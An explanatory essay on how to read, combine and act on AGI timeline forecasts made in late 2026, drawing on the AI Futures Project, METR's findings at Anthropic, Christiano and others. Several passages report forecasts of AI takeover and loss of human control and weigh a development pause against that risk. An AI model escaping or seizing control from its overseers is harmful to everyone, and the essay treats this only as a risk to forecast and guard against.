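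| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This should happen before AGI, so part of the apparent jump between April and August comes from the change of milestone.

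In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model, and its median date for automating coding completely moved three to five years later. This was largely because the new model predicted that AI would speed up research much less in the period before full coding automation. Slow progress had little to do with the change, and the project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

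By April, coding agents had improved faster than the team expected. The *q1 2026 timelines update* says Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. There was only a slight further shift in August.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on November 5. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

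METR's figures implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The December 2025 and November 2026 revisions therefore both depended on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. That speedup is hard to measure, and it moved Lifland's dates by years in both directions. His median, and probably everyone else's, isn't accurate to the nearest year.

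Lifland and colleagues also calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story, but METR's 80% time horizon is about a year behind it. A reader who hears that the world is "ahead of AI 2027" should ask which measure the claim is based on.

### Line up the milestones before comparing dates

In a November interview, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made two forecasts that are easy to confuse. He gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development doesn't slow. He also put the risk of losing control of AI in the next year at significantly more than 10% if companies go ahead at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises the interview.

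A higher number comes from his Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto that month. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts his chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That figure has no one-year deadline, and combining it with that deadline would produce a forecast Christiano never made. For shorter periods he used words instead of numbers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him describing a "high risk" within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months.

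Christiano has clearly moved towards earlier dates. Patel introduced an older interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, by calling his timelines "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The introduction doesn't name the milestone these figures refer to, so they don't show how far his estimate has moved. Christiano attributes his recent updates to AI's results in mathematics and computer science and to METR's findings at Anthropic.

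Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a slightly different event, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. He puts the odds at 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).

Surveys and prediction platforms have given later dates, but those forecasts are also older. A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median for AGI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a lot when respondents gave the year for a fixed probability instead of the probability for a fixed year, which is a good reason to check the exact question before using a survey's answer. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of the platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. The forecasters METR had consulted that year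 thought AI progress was unlikely to accelerate threefold by 2029. All of these forecasts came before this autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, so they are useful as a record of what informed people thought before that news.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Above 50% |
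| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About 33% |
| Clark, 2026 | AI trains a stronger successor alone | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | 2032 | 50% |
| Metaculus and Manifold, late 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 50% |
| AI academics, 2023 | AGI | 2047 or 2116 | 50% |

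A forecast for a harder milestone gives a minimum probability for an easier one. Superintelligence could presumably do AI research, so if Christiano gives it a one in three chance, he should give a superhuman AI researcher at least the same chance by the same date, and probably a higher one. His view may therefore be quite close to Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, although his number sounds lower.

Capability forecasts also don't translate directly into forecasts about jobs. One prediction discussed at Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027. A reader replied that its author should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But the author's central scenario had AI actually doing half of knowledge jobs within ten years of reaching that capability, so the collapse could start much later without contradicting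 the forecast.

### Combine forecasts that disagree

Someone who finds merit in several models doesn't have to pick one. Suppose a reader has three, all for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A model that expects the present acceleration to continue gives 60%, one in which progress stays fast but stops accelerating gives 25%, and one in which real research proves much harder than benchmarks gives 5%. If the reader trusts them with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined estimate is

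0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 25% + 0.3 × 5% = 29.5%

The weights are judgments, but you can calculate which judgments most affect the total. Cutting the last model's probability from 5% to zero lowers the total by only 1.5 points, while moving 0.1 of weight from that model to the first raises it by 5.5 points.

Averaging the models' median dates instead is a mistake, because the average can change even when the near-term forecasts don't. Suppose the reader moves the last model's median from 2040 to 2070 without changing its predictions for the next ten years. The weighted average of the medians becomes nine years later. Combining the probabilities for each deadline avoids this problem.

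| Deadline | Acceleration continues | Fast but steady | Real research is harder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 60% | 25% | 5% | 29.5% |
| End of 2030 | 85% | 55% | 20% | 53.5% |
| End of 2035 | 92% | 75% | 40% | about 70% |

The combined median is around mid-2030. A reader who plans only for that date will be unprepared for two outcomes that are about equally likely: the milestone arrives in the next 13 months, or it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2035.

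A reader should also allow for errors that all the models share. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in the August update, did this explicitly. His model gave an Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. That seemed too confident to him, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland made a similar adjustment to the original *AI 2027* model. It helped his forecast at the time, but always adding delay would have made his forecast worse this November.

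### When agreement adds little

In August the AI Futures Project made three estimates of the date of the Automated Coder, based on METR's time horizon, coding uplift, and the leading AI company's revenue. The dates were close. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods had "independently" given the same answer, and he became slightly more confident.

He was entitled to only a little more confidence. Each method sets only the level of capability an Automated Coder needs. The same model then turns that level into a date, using the same assumptions about computing power and how much AI speeds up research. The same people also chose the inputs, and they admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

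There is a formula for how much shared error matters. If n estimates each have a typical error e, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has a typical error of

e × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging three independent estimates, each typically wrong by 12 months, reduces the typical error to about seven months. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is still nearly 11 months, hardly better than using one method.

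The correlation seems to have been high, because one report in November contradicted an assumption that all three methods shared and so moved the whole forecast. Kwa's model isn't fully separate either, since METR describes it as based on the AI Futures model.

The November update uses more methods, but they too share a source, since they all rely heavily on what happened at Anthropic in about a year. Extending the trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating how productive its staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028. If Anthropic's progress slows for a reason specific to the company, all of these methods will fail together.

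Forecasters can overlap as much as models do. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest single source, and Christiano cites it too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and has issued some of the starkest warnings. These shared sources and ties don't make any of the forecasters wrong, but they do mean that several alarmed forecasts in one month are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

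### How far the news should move an estimate

A reader can update on news by estimating how much more likely the news was if the short forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose the reader gave the short forecast a 25% chance before the news, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the news was twice as likely under the short forecast, the odds double to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance.

| How many times likelier the news was if the short forecast is right | A 25% estimate becomes |
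|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 (no information) | 25% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 63% |

Different readers should apply different factors to METR's report, because some of its information was already public. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x six weeks earlier. A reader who had believed that estimate learned little from METR's 1.7x. Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, had much more to revise.

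In a follow-up on his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz warns against both reacting late and overreacting. He thinks many people are now making changes they should have made months ago, and asks what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. He also worries that some have gone too far and treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". The two errors probably go together, because someone who ignores a year of small signals has to make one big correction, and a single dramatic report is a poor guide to how big it should be.

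His first warning is a little overstated. METR had expected no marked acceleration, so its report's conclusion wasn't decided in advance. But outsiders can't see the most important evidence, which Anthropic redacted, and a factor of two seems more reasonable for most readers than a factor of five.

Contrary evidence came less than two weeks later. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's. This counts against a general acceleration, but less against the short forecast, which a single company could fulfill. If the finding was two-thirds as likely if the short forecast is right as if it is wrong, a reader who had gone from 25% to 40% should lower their estimate to about 31%. Few of the people who changed their dates on November 10 have announced a similar correction.

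The most extreme result in the November update comes from treating METR's estimate as exact. Lifland and colleagues ran their old model and kept only the runs in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs is February 2027, though Lifland and colleagues say only "2027". Such runs were very unlikely under the model, and they are unusual in other ways too. In the typical one, AI already matched a median researcher's judgment in September. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later. METR's figures are also consistent with a true speedup well below 1.7x, which many of the discarded runs would fit.

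METR's report also bears on two questions that readers should keep separate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence, even with a fixed number of chips. He updates strongly on the first and moderately on the second. Because the two probabilities multiply, moderate increases in each can greatly raise the chance of both. If a reader's probability of automation by some date rises from 25% to 40%, and their probability that such acceleration would follow rises from 40% to 50%, the chance of both doubles from 10% to 20%.

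### Where the two sides expect different things

Some of the loudest disagreements are over points the sides now mostly agree on. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would not be a normal technology, so more evidence that hospitals and law firms are slow to adopt today's AI won't settle much between them. They disagree about whether strong AGI is close, and on that question they expect noticeably different things over the next year.

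In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calls the forecasters competent and in many cases "stunningly accurate", but he also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is growing. The short-timeline forecasts depend on both METR's time horizon and the agents inside AI companies improving. If he is right about the gap, the horizon will keep doubling while those agents improve slowly.

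Redwood Research responded usefully to such evidence in an early 2026 post on large software tasks, which identified the estimate it had got wrong. It had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, but the ratio seemed to be around 20, so it raised its forecast for the year's progress. The finding also partly supports Naam, because such a large gap between two kinds of software task suggests that a time horizon measured on one kind of work is a poor guide to the horizon on another.

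The sides also disagree about research judgment. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research directions on tasks with checkable answers. Sceptics will want to see the same result on questions whose answers nobody can check for months. Clark thinks research judgment may matter less than people assume, because most AI research is unglamorous engineering of the kind AI already does well. He concedes that no AI system has yet produced an advance like the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

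The last indicator is revenue growth. In the podcast, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. The August update had assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue is a crude measure of ability, because a company short of chips can't sell more even when its models improve. But if growth falls far below that range while chips are plentiful, customers are finding limitations that the benchmarks miss.

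### Decide with a rough probability

titotal, the physicist who took apart the *AI 2027* model, declined to offer dates of his own because he thought precise yearly forecasts would only harden people's overconfidence. His advice was to find plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and avoid actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast did. In the AI Futures Project's reply, Lifland agrees with the advice but finds it hard to apply on its own. If extreme uncertainty means an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, the chance of it during a three-year degree is 0.3%. If it means giving some weight to what researchers at AI companies expect, the chance is many times higher.

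Lifland gives law school as an example of a choice that implies a forecast. It costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. In his illustration, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving during the degree, in which case the student would regret going, but would otherwise be glad to have gone.

Estimating the costs and benefits in dollars makes the choice clearer. Suppose the degree costs $250,000 in fees and lost pay, and adds $600,000 to later earnings if AGI doesn't arrive before graduation but nothing if it does. With a 10% chance of AGI by then, the expected gain is 0.9 × $350,000 − 0.1 × $250,000 = $290,000. The expected gain stays positive until that chance reaches about 58%.

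Suppose it is also possible to wait a year, at a cost of $30,000, and that the year would show whether AGI was about to arrive. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $25,000 if the probability is 10%, which is less than it costs, and $75,000 if the probability is 30%, which is more. The forecast therefore affects *when* to study law but hardly affects *whether* to. Waiting becomes worthwhile above 12%, or above 24% if the year would settle the question in only half of cases.

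So the student can't avoid making a forecast, as Lifland argues, but titotal is right that it needn't be precise. The student only has to know which side of 12% or 24% the probability is on. The relevant event is a fall in demand for new lawyers, which could come before AGI or years after it.

The same comparison works for a company or a government. A precaution is worth its cost when

probability of the event × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

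| Who decides | Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student | Wait a year before law school | $30,000 | $250,000 | 12% |
| A company | Rent offices for three years, not ten | $450,000 | $3.5 million | 13% |
| A government | Pause frontier AI development for a year | $200 billion | $11 trillion | 2% |

The company's ten-year lease costs $1 million a year, and the three-year lease costs 15% more. If AI lets the company halve its office staff after three years, the long lease wastes half the rent for the remaining seven years. The probability of halving the staff by then depends on how fast the company can change, so a software company and a hospital should use different probabilities even if they agree about AGI.

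For the government, the event is a loss of control over AI within the year. The cost estimate assumes that a pause would wipe out the whole boost from the AI boom, about 0.6% of US GDP by Furman's estimate. The benefit estimate assumes that a pause would prevent a third of the danger, and it values losing control at one year's GDP, which is surely too low since the loss may be irreversible. On these figures, a pause is worthwhile if the probability of losing control is 2%, a fifth of Christiano's 10%.

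That result depends heavily on the pause working. Christiano warns that AI companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models. If a rival steals a dangerous model during a pause, the company has to race against someone less careful, and the pause might prevent nothing or do harm. He therefore wants companies to slow down now and use the time to improve their security. A low threshold is also easy to abuse, because anyone who makes the imagined loss large enough can justify almost any measure. Debate over government measures should focus mostly on whether they would work and what harm they would do, including delaying medical benefits and, after a false alarm, reducing people's trust in warnings.

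The consequences of a missed warning and a false alarm also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The student who waits can apply next year, and the company can sign a longer lease later. Selling a house or abandoning a career because of a memo is much harder to undo, and so is releasing a dangerous system. Mowshowitz expects early dates, but his view here is close to titotal's. He rejects any plan that relies on the crucial events coming after 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if they do.

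### What to watch until the end of 2027

Time passing without the predicted event is itself evidence against the forecast. Suppose that in the three models above, 40 of the first's 60 percentage points, 15 of the second's 25 and 3 of the third's 5 were for arrival by the end of September 2027. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by then, the combined chance of one by the end of the year falls from 29.5% to about 13%, even without any other evidence against the forecast.

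This rule doesn't apply after a pause, because the short forecasts assume that nobody slows development. The observations in the table also overlap, so three good results from one new model should count as little more than one. Outsiders would learn more if companies published comparable data. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has released figures on how its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same.

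The thresholds for time horizons, revenue and task success below extend trends described earlier.

| When | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | METR measures a 50% time horizon above 100 hours, which Cotra had called plausible | The best models are still near a 40-hour working week |
| End of March 2027 | A company lets AI choose most of its experiments and its progress speeds up | Nothing resembles the "powerful AI" that Anthropic officially expected by early 2027 (this mainly discredits company timetables and the February 2027 result) |
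| May 2027 | The leading AI company earns over $225 billion a year, five times Anthropic's figure of May 2026 | It earns under $135 billion, although chips are available |
| Mid-2027 | Outside assessors find progress at Anthropic above 2.5 times its old pace, or a clear acceleration at a second company | Anthropic's pace falls back towards 1.3 times, or stays at double only because spending on AI agents keeps soaring |
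| October 2027 | OpenAI's agents complete over 60% of tasks that take people four to eight hours, up from 35% | They complete under 45% |
| November 2027 | METR's 50% horizon passes ten working weeks, and its judgment tasks improve as well | The horizon is under three weeks, or only the checkable tasks improve |
| End of December 2027 | A leading company would keep its AI researchers over its human ones if it had to choose | People still set the research direction everywhere, and companies still compete hard to hire them |
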